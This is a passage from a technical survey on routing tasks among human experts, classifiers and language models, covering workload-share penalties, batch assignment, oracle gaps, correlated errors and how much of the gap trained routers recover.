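The penalty ηQₐ replaces the price λₐ, and the constant η sets how heavily the router penalizes an agent that has received more than its share. Suppose the original hospital has even shares, η is 0.5, the router has both readers' accuracies, and the first three scans are common, common and rare. The classifier gets the first scan, which raises its counter to 0.5. On the second, its score is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so the human gets the scan with 0.85. The classifier's counter then returns to zero and the human's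 rises to 0.5. On the third, the human's score is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, so the classifier gets the scan with 0.60, even though the human is 20 points more accurate on rare scans. With η at 0.1, the classifier would have read both common scans and the human the rare one.

A small η therefore favours accuracy, and a large one keeps the shares on target from task to task. Wu and colleagues tested this on images of tissue that might contain tumours. The error rate fell as η got smaller, and at η = 5 the router did little better than a random split.

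The main experiments set η to 0.5. With two agents, this guarantees that neither ever gets more than eight tasks above its share, however long the stream. The matching guarantee for accuracy is much weaker, limiting the average loss per task, compared with the best rule, to η plus the loss from estimation errors. A loss of 0.5 per task would wipe out any realistic gain, so the case for this setting rests on experiments, in which the router beat a random split on all eight datasets.

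Wu and colleagues also checked the counters on an artificial problem with a known answer. The context was a single number drawn from a normal distribution. Agent 1's accuracy rose with this number and agent 2's fell, and their shares were 30% and 70%. In theory, agent 1's price should exceed agent 2's by 0.481. Over the last 500 tasks in streams of 5,000, the counters implied an average difference of 0.471, and the final shares averaged 30.0% and 70.0%. The counters thus found roughly the right price on average, but the price on any one task could be far off, because with η at 0.5 a single task given to agent 1 can raise the implied difference by 0.7.

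The price can also come from a real queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can pass queries to human experts, who may have a backlog. The best rule sends a query to the experts when the expected cost of a wrong answer from the model is greater than the cost of a review plus the cost of the extra waiting it would cause. Suppose no more queries will arrive, each waiting query costs h per period, and the experts finish one review per period with probability s. Adding a query to b others then costs h(b + 1)/s in waiting, so adding the tenth query costs ten times as much as adding the first. In Wu and colleagues' method, by contrast, an expert's price rises when they have handled more than the set share, even if they are idle.

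### Assigning tasks in batches

A router that assigns tasks one at a time can't take later tasks into account. If the tasks can wait, it can assign a batch of them together. Wu and colleagues first set the number of tasks each agent gets from the batch. With 11 tasks and equal shares, one agent gets six and the other five, and the counters even this out in later batches. A standard network-flow algorithm then finds the assignment with the highest total estimated accuracy.

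They tested this on a bank's customer records, predicting which customers would open a term deposit. Batches of 100 gave a modest but consistent improvement over assigning one task at a time. As the batch size grew from a few tasks to the whole dataset, the error rate fell and then rose. Very small batches made control of the shares noisy, while very large ones delayed the feedback from which the router learns about the agents. A router that already knew the agents' accuracies would not be harmed by delayed feedback, but its users would still wait longer for answers.

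Batches are also the natural unit for setting limits on people's workloads. Alves and colleagues point out that a workload balanced over a month may not be balanced each day, and that analysts have different schedules and days off. Their system therefore takes a separate limit for each analyst in each batch. The limits can change from day to day without retraining, because the system estimates the analysts' accuracy first and applies the limits only when it assigns cases.

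A simpler method gives each case to the expert with the highest estimated accuracy or, if that expert has reached capacity, to the next best. This method ignores comparative advantage. In the hospital with the upgraded classifier, it would give the classifier the first half of every batch, whether the scans are common or rare, and do no better than a random split.

Alves and colleagues compared the two methods on alerts about possibly fraudulent bank account applications. Nine simulated analysts and a classifier each handled about a tenth of the alerts, in six scenarios that differed in the alert rate and in the relative cost of the two kinds of mistake. Their system did significantly better than the next-best method in five scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive. On average, it reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4%. In one scenario, the cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed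 fraud as 1, was 3.40 for their system, 3.63 for the next-best method, 4.0 for random assignment and 4.58 for the classifier alone. In three of the six scenarios, the average cost of the next-best method was no lower than that of random assignment.

These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from assigning the whole batch at once, because the two methods also estimated accuracy differently. Alves and colleagues fitted one model to the whole team, while the next-best method used a separate model for each analyst.

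Alves and colleagues also warn that a highly skilled analyst may get the hardest cases and end up with a worse record than less skilled analysts, which matters if managers judge people by their accuracy. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would also supply data for retraining.

### Building limits into training

Other work on learning to defer manages workload during training. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, add a penalty for using each expert to the quantity that training minimises. The designer chooses these penalties by hand, and the resulting workloads depend on them, so a penalty discourages the use of an expert without guaranteeing any particular workload. With fixed shares, the designer sets the workloads directly and the penalties follow from them.

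During training, Zhang and colleagues adjust penalties to keep the human's share of the cases between a lower and an upper bound. The penalty for deferring rises when the share goes above the upper bound, and a penalty for deferring too little rises when it drops below the lower bound. Bounds of 55% and 65%, for example, leave the classifier with about 40% of the cases. Their system also accounts for the fatigue of their simulated human. It beat four earlier methods on four image datasets at every workload they tested. The test favored their system, however, because the earlier methods assume that a person's accuracy stays constant.

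*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes another method, by Nguyen and colleagues, which builds workload constraints into the training of a probabilistic model. The model can also learn even when some experts' answers are missing. The budget in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) limits how many expert judgments the designer collects for training, not how many cases each expert handles afterwards.

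Researchers also disagree about whether to train the classifier with these limits in mind. Okati and colleagues prove that the best model for answering every input is usually not the best one for a system that passes some inputs to experts, because the model's mistakes on those inputs no longer count. The model can do better by specialising in the inputs it will keep. Alves and colleagues argue against specialising in real workplaces, because a specialised classifier is weakest on the cases it would normally pass on, and it would have to answer them itself when several experts are away. Specialising therefore makes more sense where the experts' availability is steady.

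## How disagreement and shared errors cap the gain

The hospital's six-point gain depends only on how accurate each reader is on each kind of scan, not on whether the two readers make their mistakes on the same scans. But the overlap between their mistakes determines the most that any assignment rule could gain, which is what the hospital would gain by picking the right reader for every scan.

### Two meanings of disagreement

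Wu and colleagues call contexts where one agent is more accurate than the other disagreement regions. Disagreement usually means that two agents give different answers to the same input, which can happen even when they are equally accurate in a given context.

Suppose two readers judge whether scans show a tumour. Each is right on 80% of scans of every kind, and they make their mistakes independently, so they disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of scans. But because they are equally accurate on every kind of scan, assigning scans by kind is no more accurate than giving them all to one reader.

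Suppose a hospital has an old and a new version of a classifier, which give the same answer on 96% of scans. The other 4% consist of two unusual kinds of scan, each making up 2% of the total. On the first kind, the new version is always right and the old one always wrong, and on the second kind the reverse is true. The accuracy gap is 100 points on both kinds, even though the versions rarely disagree. Sending each kind to the version that gets it right gains two percentage points over using either version alone.

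An accuracy gap does need some answer disagreement. If one agent is 20 points more accurate than another in some context, it must be right where the other is wrong on at least 20% of the inputs there. So |Δ(x)| is never larger than the chance that exactly one agent is right in context x. When exactly one is right, their answers differ. Averaging over contexts gives

E|Δ| ≤ P(exactly one is right) ≤ answer disagreement.

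### The oracle gap for two agents

The *oracle gap* is the share of inputs that the best fixed agent gets wrong and some other agent gets right. An oracle, which is right whenever any agent is, would exceed the best fixed agent's accuracy by exactly this much.

For two agents, it follows from a simple count. Let agent 1 be the better one overall, let a be the share of inputs that only agent 1 gets right, and let b be the share that only agent 2 gets right. Inputs that both get right add equally to both accuracies, so μ₁ − μ₂ = a − b. The share on which exactly one is right is a + b. The oracle gap is b, so

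oracle gap = (P(exactly one is right) − |μ₁ − μ₂|)/2.

The earlier formula for the gain from contextual assignment, (E|Δ| − |μ₁ − μ₂|)/2, differs from the formula for the oracle gap only in its first term, which is E|Δ| instead of the chance that exactly one agent is right. Since E|Δ| can't exceed that chance, contextual assignment can't gain more than the oracle gap.

In a yes-or-no task, when two answers differ, exactly one is right, so answer disagreement can replace the first term in the formula. An operator can measure it without knowing the correct answers. If two classifiers agree on 96% of scans, no router can beat the better one's accuracy by more than two percentage points. With more than two possible answers, both agents can be wrong in different ways. Such inputs add to answer disagreement but not to the oracle gap, so half the answer disagreement is still an upper limit on the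 gap, but a looser one.

High accuracy also limits the possible gain. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out that two decision-makers who are each 95% accurate must be both right or both wrong on at least 90% of inputs. Exactly one is therefore right on at most 10%, and the oracle gap is at most five points.

The hospital's oracle gap depends on how its two readers' errors overlap:

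| Overlap of errors within each kind of scan | Exactly one is right | Oracle gap | Gain from contextual assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 0.130 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| As much as independent errors would give | 0.262 | 0.126 | 0.060 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.155 | 0.060 |

With independent errors, exactly one reader is right on 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 18.5% of common scans and on 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 44% of rare ones. The weighted average is 0.262, so the gain is capped at (0.262 − 0.01) / 2 = 0.126. The hospital's rule achieves less than half of that. It gives every common scan to the classifier, including the few that the classifier misreads and the human would have read correctly. To do better, the hospital would need to know more about each scan than whether it is common or rare.

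Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, so the same model can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and an operator runs two copies of it independently. At least one copy will be right on 91% of questions, so the oracle gap is 21 points, but choosing a copy before it answers gains nothing. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) therefore separates the usual oracle, which chooses after seeing the answers, from the best possible router that commits to one model beforehand. Only the usual oracle's score depends on whether the models' random errors coincide.

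### When every agent is wrong

For a pool of any size, let β be the share of inputs on which every agent is wrong. A rule that returns one of the agents' answers must be wrong on all of these, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. This ceiling applies to routers, majority votes and *cascades*, which run a cheap model first and then a stronger one if its confidence appears low. It doesn't apply to a system that averages numerical estimates or writes a new answer from several drafts.

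The oracle gap is the best fixed agent's error rate minus β. In the hospital with independent errors, both readers are wrong on 2.9% of scans, so the gap is again 0.155 − 0.029 = 0.126.

A low β therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 language models on an easy mix of benchmarks and on MMLU-Pro, which is harder. In both tests, all 15 models were wrong at once on about 3% of questions. But the best single model was wrong on 7.7% of the easy mix and 15% of MMLU-Pro, so the oracle gap was 4.4 points on the easy mix and 12 points on MMLU-Pro.

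Researchers more often report the correlation between two models' errors, averaged over all pairs. With two agents, this correlation and the two accuracies are enough to calculate β. With three or more they aren't, as Chen shows with an example that works out as follows. Two pools of three agents each answer four questions:

| Question | Right in pool A | Right in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three agents | Nobody |
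| 2 | Only agent 1 | Agents 2 and 3 |
| 3 | Only agent 2 | Agents 1 and 3 |
| 4 | Only agent 3 | Agents 1 and 2 |

In both pools, every agent is right on two questions and any two agents are wrong together on exactly one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But β is zero in pool A and one quarter in pool B, so a perfect router would score 100% with pool A and 75% with pool B. A majority vote would score 25% with pool A and 75% with pool B. A pool that does badly under majority voting can therefore still have a lot to gain from assignment.

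*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen language models, and the results somewhat resembled those for pool A. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model scored 90.5%, while a majority vote scored 84.3%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which helps explain how wrong answers could win the vote. The oracle gap between 98.4% and 90.5% was 7.9 points, but nobody showed that a router could achieve any of that gain.

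Adding agents can lower β, but only as long as the new ones solve something that the others can't. In a simple model that Chen uses, a share π of questions defeats every agent, and on the rest each agent errs independently with probability α₀. With m agents,

β = π + (1 − π)α₀ᵐ.

If π is 5% and α₀ is 20%, β is 8.8% with two agents and 5.03% with five, and adding more agents can't bring it below 5%. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, found a similar levelling off in link prediction, which means filling in missing facts such as the capital of France. They used twelve methods and trained most of them 20 times with different random seeds. Even runs of a single method differed enough that the oracle scored far above a typical run. But the oracle's score soon stopped rising as they added runs, and there were some queries that no method could solve.

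### Sixty-seven language models

Chen also measured β in a much larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers. They ranged from the leading models of June 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to small open models. Not every model completed every test:

| Test | Models | Questions | Best model | Oracle | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 67 | 330 | 0.836 | 0.948 | 17 (5.2%) |
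| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 0.825 | 0.921 | 5 (7.9%) |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science, multiple choice) | 52 | 130 | 0.846 | 1.000 | 0 |

On MATH-500, β was 0.052, and Chen compared this with the prediction of a *single-factor model*. As *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes it, each model's error depends on one hidden factor that all the models share, such as a question's difficulty, plus independent noise. The pairwise correlations determine the strength of the shared factor. Fitted to the 67 models, the single-factor model predicts a β of 0.021, so the models all failed together about 2.5 times as often as predicted. Giving every pair of models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 0.023.

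The excess grew with the size of the pool. The prediction was necessarily exact for random pairs of models, and the ratio then rose steadily to 2.5 for the full pool. One would expect this if there are questions that every model gets wrong, as in the formula with π.

The size of the excess is uncertain because the result is based on only 17 questions. The 95% interval for β runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and the 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.4. Chen also found an excess on a harder set of mathematics problems, where all the models failed on 13 of 298. On the programming problems, the excess was about 3.1 times. The ratio also depends heavily on the method. Using an ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong scores, instead of the correlation between the hidden factors behind them, would have made the excess on MATH-500 appear to be 32 times.

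A wrong answer key could produce the same pattern, because every model that solved the problem would be marked wrong. In the programming test, Chen kept only problems whose published solution passed the grader. In mathematics, a few faulty keys among the 17 questions would noticeably lower β.

Even a rough estimate of β can show that a router is not worth building. With β at the lower end of its interval, 3.0%, the ceiling on MATH-500 is 97.0%, so no router, vote or cascade could beat the best model by more than 13.4 points. If such a bound is smaller than the gain needed to justify the extra cost, there is no reason to build the system. The calculation needs only existing results from every model on one set of questions with known answers.

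### The effect of answer format

For every GPQA-Diamond question, at least one of the 52 models was right, but this may overstate the opportunity for routing because luck could produce the same result in such a large pool. The questions have four options, so if even 18 models guessed independently at random, all of them would miss a given question only 0.6% of the time.

Chen therefore removed the options and had 18 models answer the same questions in their own words, with a panel of five language models marking the answers. All 18 were wrong on ten of the 79 questions for which every model's answer was available (12.7%, 95% interval 6.2% to 22.0%). β had been close to zero in multiple-choice form. Average accuracy also fell, from 0.66 to 0.51 among the models that took both versions.

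The figure depends on how strictly the panel marks. β rises to 24.1% if an answer counts as correct only when the judges are unanimous, and drops to 3.8% if one favourable judge is enough. Chen concludes that the format matters more than the subject. A multiple-choice test can make a router's oracle gap look larger than it would be in ordinary use, where users don't supply four options.

### How much of the oracle gap four routers captured

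Chen trained routers only on the easy mix of benchmarks, with the 15-model pool. The questions came from school mathematics, competition mathematics, science exams and general knowledge. The oracle gap was already small, at 4.4 points.

A simple router based on each question's words and subject scored 0.906 on questions it had not seen, compared with 0.901 for the best single model. That is 9% of the oracle gap, with an interval from −67% to 50%. A stronger router, which predicted each model's chance of success separately, captured −9%, slightly worse than the best single model. Another, which predicted the best model directly, captured −127%, so it lost more accuracy than a perfect router would have gained. Chen also gave GPT-5-mini each question with a short description of every model's strengths. It chose the best single model every time, so it captured 0%.

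Chen's explanation is that when the leading models differ, it is hard to predict from a question's wording which one will be right. The trial fits this explanation but can't establish it, because the routers had little to learn from. The mix had only 480 questions, and few of them separated the best model from the others. Chen also had no stored questions from the larger 67-model tests, so nobody has tried a router on the wider gaps in those tests.

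### Correlated errors among language models

The largest measurement of shared errors covers older models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the stored answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard, HELM, and of 349 on another, run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched:

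| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture, or were more accurate. On HELM, agreement was about 5.5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, compared with 2.2 points when the two models shared a company. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

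These figures matter more for voting than for assignment, because when both models are wrong, a router fails whether or not their wrong answers match. The figures do show how much answer disagreement is useless to a router. If two models are both wrong on 20% of questions and, as on HELM, give different wrong answers to 40% of those, then on 8% of all questions they disagree but no assignment rule can help.

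*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a broader measure. Among cases where at least one of two models is wrong, it counts how often both give the same wrong answer. A low score can mean that one model is often right when the other is wrong, which a router can exploit. But it can also mean that both are often wrong in different ways, in which case routing between them doesn't help.

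Models also share errors when they estimate numbers. On Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 small models. Extreme questions inflate this figure, and measures that limit their influence give 0.64 to 0.67. Models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors than other models, unlike in Kim and colleagues' data. Wrong answer keys explained little of the correlation, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect keys changed the models' shared error by about 5%.

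For forecasts of real events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation may come from how error is calculated. If a forecast's error is its stated probability minus the outcome, two forecasters who always say about 50% will have almost perfectly correlated errors, because the same outcomes are subtracted from both forecasts. The comparison with humans is informative only if the human figures were calculated the same way on similar questions.

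### Shared errors between people and vision models

Work on human vision uses a measure called *error consistency*, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced for comparing people with image classifiers. Let c be the share of images on which two agents are both right or both wrong, and let c₀ be the share that independent errors would give, μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂). Then

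κ = (c − c₀)/(1 − c₀).

κ is zero when the agents share no more errors than chance would produce, and one when they fail on exactly the same images. The share of images that exactly one agent gets right is 1 − c = (1 − κ)(1 − c₀), so κ and the two accuracies determine the oracle gap.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues tested people and classifiers on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They found a κ of 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard classifier. Classifiers were much more alike, with a κ as high as 0.79 between two networks of different design. Adding a second classifier of that generation would therefore have helped less than one would expect from its different design.

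Later models are closer to people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, give figures for a benchmark of distorted images, which people saw for a fifth of a second. They also found that blurring the images before a classifier saw them made its errors more human. Their figures imply roughly these ceilings for a person paired with another agent:

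| Person paired with | Accuracy of partner | κ | Oracle accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| OpenCLIP, a large image classifier | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| OpenCLIP with blurred images | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.85 |

The last column is approximate because the published κ and accuracy values are averages over many sets of images. Blurring lowered the ceiling by about four points, partly because the classifier became less accurate and partly because it shared more of the person's errors. Researchers who want a model of human vision would count the blurred version as an improvement, but it is less useful when paired with a person.

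A low κ alone doesn't show that two agents complement each other. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that κ is zero whenever one agent is always right, however inaccurate the other is, and in that case the oracle gap is also zero. The paper also shows that κ is noisy. With 400 images, its 95% interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between human pairs and human-machine pairs. When the researchers reanalysed earlier benchmarks, the difference between people and machines held up, but many differences between individual models did not.

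Results for newer models vary widely. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models trained on web-scale data. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects and compared them with ten people, whose average κ with one another was 0.49. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, shared errors with people at least as much as people did with one another. The other 30 had a median κ of about 0.38, so a person would still recognise some silhouettes that these models missed.

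## How much the input reveals about who will be right

A large oracle gap may yield no usable gain, because a router can use only the input, which may not show who will be right. For example, if a hospital's mix of scans is the same every day, a router that uses only the day of the week can gain nothing.

### Three gains from the same pool

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, separate three quantities, each an improvement in accuracy over the best fixed agent:

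- the oracle gap
- the best gain possible from a declared signal, which is all the information that the router may use before any agent answers
- the gain of a trained router on inputs that it didn't see in training

The signal plays the role of the context x. It might be the full wording of a question or only a task label.

The best gain from a signal can't be negative, because a rule can always ignore the signal and use the best fixed agent. It can't exceed the oracle gap either, however many agents there are. In any context, each agent's chance of being right is at most the chance that at least one agent is right. If b is the best fixed agent, then

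μ_b(x) ≤ maxₐ μₐ(x) ≤ P(at least one agent is right, given x).

Averaging over contexts and subtracting b's overall accuracy gives

0 ≤ best gain from the signal ≤ oracle gap.

The best gain is zero exactly when b dominates every other agent. It equals the oracle gap exactly when each context has an agent that is right whenever any agent is. This happens in the hospital if the two readers' errors overlap as much as possible. The human then misreads every common scan that the classifier misreads, and the classifier misreads every rare scan that the human misreads, so the best gain and the oracle gap are both 0.06.

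A more detailed signal can raise the best gain without changing the oracle gap. Suppose a tenth of the common scans are blurred, and the classifier's accuracy is 0.59 on these and 0.99 on the other common scans, so its average on common scans is still 0.95. The human scores 0.85 on both. Blurred common scans make up 7% of all scans, so sending them to the human raises the best gain by 0.07 × (0.85 − 0.59) ≈ 0.018, from 0.06 to 0.078.

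A trained router's gain can't exceed the best gain from the signal it uses, but it can be negative.

### When the router misjudges the input

Suppose the referral notes are missing and a program guesses the kind of each scan, with the same error rate e on common and rare scans. The router then picks the better reader with probability 1 − e, so the earlier formula for an imperfect router becomes

gain over the classifier = 0.06(1 − e) − 0.07e = 0.06 − 0.13e.

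If the router's error rate is 20%, the gain is 0.034. The gain falls to zero at an error rate of about 46%. For any two agents and a constant error rate e, the gain is e × E|Δ| lower than the best gain.

At e = 0.5 the program guesses at random, and following its guesses lowers the hospital's accuracy by half a percentage point, so the router's gain is −0.005. The best possible gain from this signal is zero, which a rule can achieve by ignoring the guesses. When e is between 0.46 and 0.5, the guesses still carry a little information about the kind of scan, but not enough to make the human the better choice, whatever the program guesses.

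The break-even point is much harder to reach when one agent is far stronger. *Zoom Consistency* (2026) compares two models on 1,581 tasks that involve finding an item in a screenshot. The stronger model alone was right on 383 tasks, and the weaker model alone was right on 79. A router beats the stronger model only if it fixes more errors than it adds, so more than half of its switches to the weaker model on these 462 tasks must be correct. If it switched at random, only 17% would be.

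### An audit of eight language models

Shihab and colleagues measured oracle gaps and router gains for eight open models from six families. The models were small, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The baseline was the best model for each test, and the routers saw only the question:

| Test | Best model | Oracle | Oracle gap in points (95% interval) | Best router's gain in points | Share recovered |
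|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 (1.6 to 18.1) | 1.4 | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 65.7% | 93.7% | 28.0 (16.2 to 39.3) | 2.6 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.0% | 86.0% | 20.0 (4.1 to 35.6) | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.7% | 91.3% | 30.7 (18.1 to 42.6) | 2.3 | 7.6% |

One of the twelve routers, a text encoder trained to predict each model's chance of being right, did best on all four tests. Its gains amount to three to eight questions per test, out of 200 in GSM8K and 300 in each of the others.

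The intervals in the table are wider than usual because they account for how the researchers chose the baseline. A conventional interval assumes the best model was chosen in advance. Here, it was the model that scored highest on the same questions, and another sample might have put a different model first. Shihab and colleagues therefore calculate separate intervals for the oracle and each of the eight models, wide enough that all nine hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. The lower limit for the gap is the oracle's lower limit minus the highest upper limit among the models. On ARC-Challenge, this widens the gap's interval from 6.6–13.6 points to 1.6–18.1.

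Shihab and colleagues apply the same method to the best of eleven policies. Three of the eleven are trained routers, including the strongest, and the other eight always use one model. The interval for the best policy's gain starts at zero on every test, so these intervals don't establish their claim that strong routers beat the best fixed model. The intervals don't rule out a large gain either, because their upper limits run from 12 to 21 points.

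As on GPQA-Diamond, luck may account for much of the oracle gap on the three multiple-choice tests. If eight models guessed independently, at least one of them would be right on 90% of questions, and the oracle scored only 91.3% on MMLU. But the best router recovered just as little of the gap on GSM8K, where the models had to produce a number rather than choose an option.

Some selection methods lowered accuracy. On GSM8K, choosing the most confident model's answer corrected 16 of the best model's mistakes but replaced 39 of its right answers with wrong ones, which reduced accuracy by 11.5 points. This method had a considerable advantage over a router because it could use all eight models' answers.

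Adding models that were right where a strong model was wrong didn't reliably improve accuracy. For each test, Shihab and colleagues started with one strong model, added two others chosen to correctly answer as many of the questions it missed as possible, and used the answer from the most confident of the three. On held-out HellaSwag questions, the first model was wrong and at least one added model was right 24.7% of the time, and accuracy rose by 6 points. On MMLU this happened 15.3% of the time, and accuracy didn't change. On GSM8K it happened 13% of the time, but accuracy fell by 11 points.

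### What a failed router proves

If a router gains nothing, this shows only that this router found nothing useful in this signal with the data it had. The best rule may be too complicated for that type of router, or training may have failed to find it. The labels can also be the problem. If several models answer a question correctly but the designer arbitrarily labels only one as the right choice, the router learns to treat the others as wrong.

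One router's failure to benefit from the input doesn't show that the input is uninformative, because the same type of router may succeed with a different representation of it. In *VidRouteBench* (Wang, 2026), routers chose among 16 text-to-video options, each a model with particular settings. After training on 1,220 prompts, a router that represented prompts by their word counts improved a quality score by 0.009 at a given budget, no better than the 0.010 from a control with shuffled labels. The same type of router gained 0.168 when it used a language model's numerical summary of each prompt.

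Showing that a signal is useless requires an upper limit on the gain from using it. Shihab and colleagues derive such a limit for signals with few values, such as task labels. For each label, they estimate the highest plausible accuracy of each model and take the largest of these estimates. They then average the results over the labels. If that average barely beats always using the best single model, no router that sees only the label is worth building. The method doesn't work for the full wording of questions, because almost every question is unique, which leaves no repeated cases to average.

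Even a simple task label can help predict which model will be right. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) tested fourteen models on 294 questions of seven types, in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran the test twice and counted a model as right on a question only if it was right both times. The best single model answered 245 questions correctly, and at least one other model answered 29 of the rest correctly. Choosing one model for each task type recovered 21 of those 29, and choosing one for each combination of type and language recovered 23.

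These figures are probably too high, because Lee used the same questions to pick the models and to score them. Each combination of task type and language had only 14 questions. Each task type also came from a single source, so the task-type label may partly reflect differences between the sources.

Lee's 72% and the much lower shares in the audit are compatible. Lee compared the choices with one model used for every type of task. Shihab and colleagues had already chosen the best model for each test, so their routers had to find differences among questions of the same type. Together, the results suggest that the type of task reveals a good deal about which model will be right, and that the wording of a question within a type reveals much less.

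Some of the missing information may not be in the question. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) compares two signals on GSM8K. Measuring how much a model's answers vary across several attempts at a question scored 0.872, while looking up similar past questions scored 0.607. The paper proposes a test of whether a better representation of the question would close this gap. If a trained representation predicts the outcomes much better but routing doesn't improve, the question itself lacks the necessary information. The comparison covers only one dataset and one pair of models, and the better signal requires several answers before routing.

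### Random variation that looks like specialisation

Recorded answers can also make the oracle gap look larger than it is. Suppose two models each try a question four times, and one is right three times and the other once. The first may look like the specialist only by chance, because randomly splitting the eight results into two groups of four puts at least three of the four right answers in one group 49% of the time. An oracle that picks the model with the better record on each question therefore benefits from luck as well as real strengths.

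Such variation persisted even after Lee set the models' randomness to zero and fixed the random seed, with 5.4% of the 4,116 scores changing between the two runs. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports that for AI agents that operate websites, the unstable results are concentrated in the tasks on which different options succeed, which are the tasks a router has to learn from. *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* reports that rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change which model appears suitable.

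Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, used shuffling to test how much of an oracle gap could be due to chance. They trained five versions of one vision-language model that differed only in their random seed, and each version tried 240 geometry problems 16 times. A version counted as solving a problem if it was right in at least two of its 16 attempts (a 10% threshold). Picking the best version for each problem appeared to solve an additional 11.3% of the problems compared with the best single version, an oracle gap of 0.113.

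They then took the 80 results for each problem and divided them at random into five groups of 16. This removes any real difference between the versions but keeps the difficulty of each problem. The average gap was still 0.096, and 7.4% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the original. A second test also preserved each version's total number of right answers, in case one version was better overall, and the figure was 6.3%. Neither result is significant at the usual 5% level.

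However, the remaining 0.017 is not an estimate of the real gap, because in simulations with real differences between versions, the excess over the shuffled average was only 14% to 35% of the true gap. When the true gap was about 0.05, each test detected it only half the time. Cakiroglu and colleagues also chose the versions using eight of the 16 attempts and scored them on the other eight, which left a gap of 0.020. The five versions may therefore have had small real strengths that the experiment couldn't reliably detect.

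Sometimes a router cannot use strengths that models really have. When Cakiroglu and colleagues added five versions of a smaller model, the second test clearly detected specialisation, but none of their routers gained anything. In another experiment, they artificially gave each version an advantage on problems with a particular visible feature. A router then recovered 0.079 of an oracle gap of 0.146.

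Wang generated new videos to test how much of the gap was due to luck. Picking the best of four options for each of 150 prompts gave a gap of 0.426 when Wang used the same videos for picking and scoring. When Wang scored the same choices on videos made with a different random seed, the gap was 0.199, so 47% of the original gap was reproducible. A good router could probably use more than that, because a choice based on one video per option is itself partly luck.

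Chance played a much smaller part in the results of *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied nine language models. The study generated ten answers from each model to each question and counted the model as right if most were correct. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, which kept about 93% of its lead over the best router. This check removes most of the luck of a single answer but not all the uncertainty, because a model that is right 60% of the time counts the same as one that is always right.

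These results probably differ in large part because the pools of models differ. Versions of a model that differ only in their random seed are unlikely to develop different strengths, so chance can produce most of the apparent gap. Lee's fourteen models were more varied, and requiring two right answers instead of one reduced the number of questions that routing could improve only from 31 to 29. For pools like Lee's and that of Lu and colleagues, luck alone doesn't explain why routers fall so far short of the oracle.

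### Testing whether the accuracy gap changes sign

Without workload limits, an operator needs to know whether Δ(x) changes sign. Medical researchers face the same question when a treatment that helps some patients might harm others. Statisticians call such a reversal a *qualitative interaction*, and Gail and Simon published a test for it in 1985.

To apply the test to two agents, an analyst divides the inputs into groups and estimates the accuracy gap D in each, with its standard error s. The analyst then calculates (D/s)² for each group and sums the results separately for the groups where agent 1 leads and those where agent 2 leads. The test uses the smaller sum, so it detects a reversal only if there is strong evidence that each agent leads in some groups.

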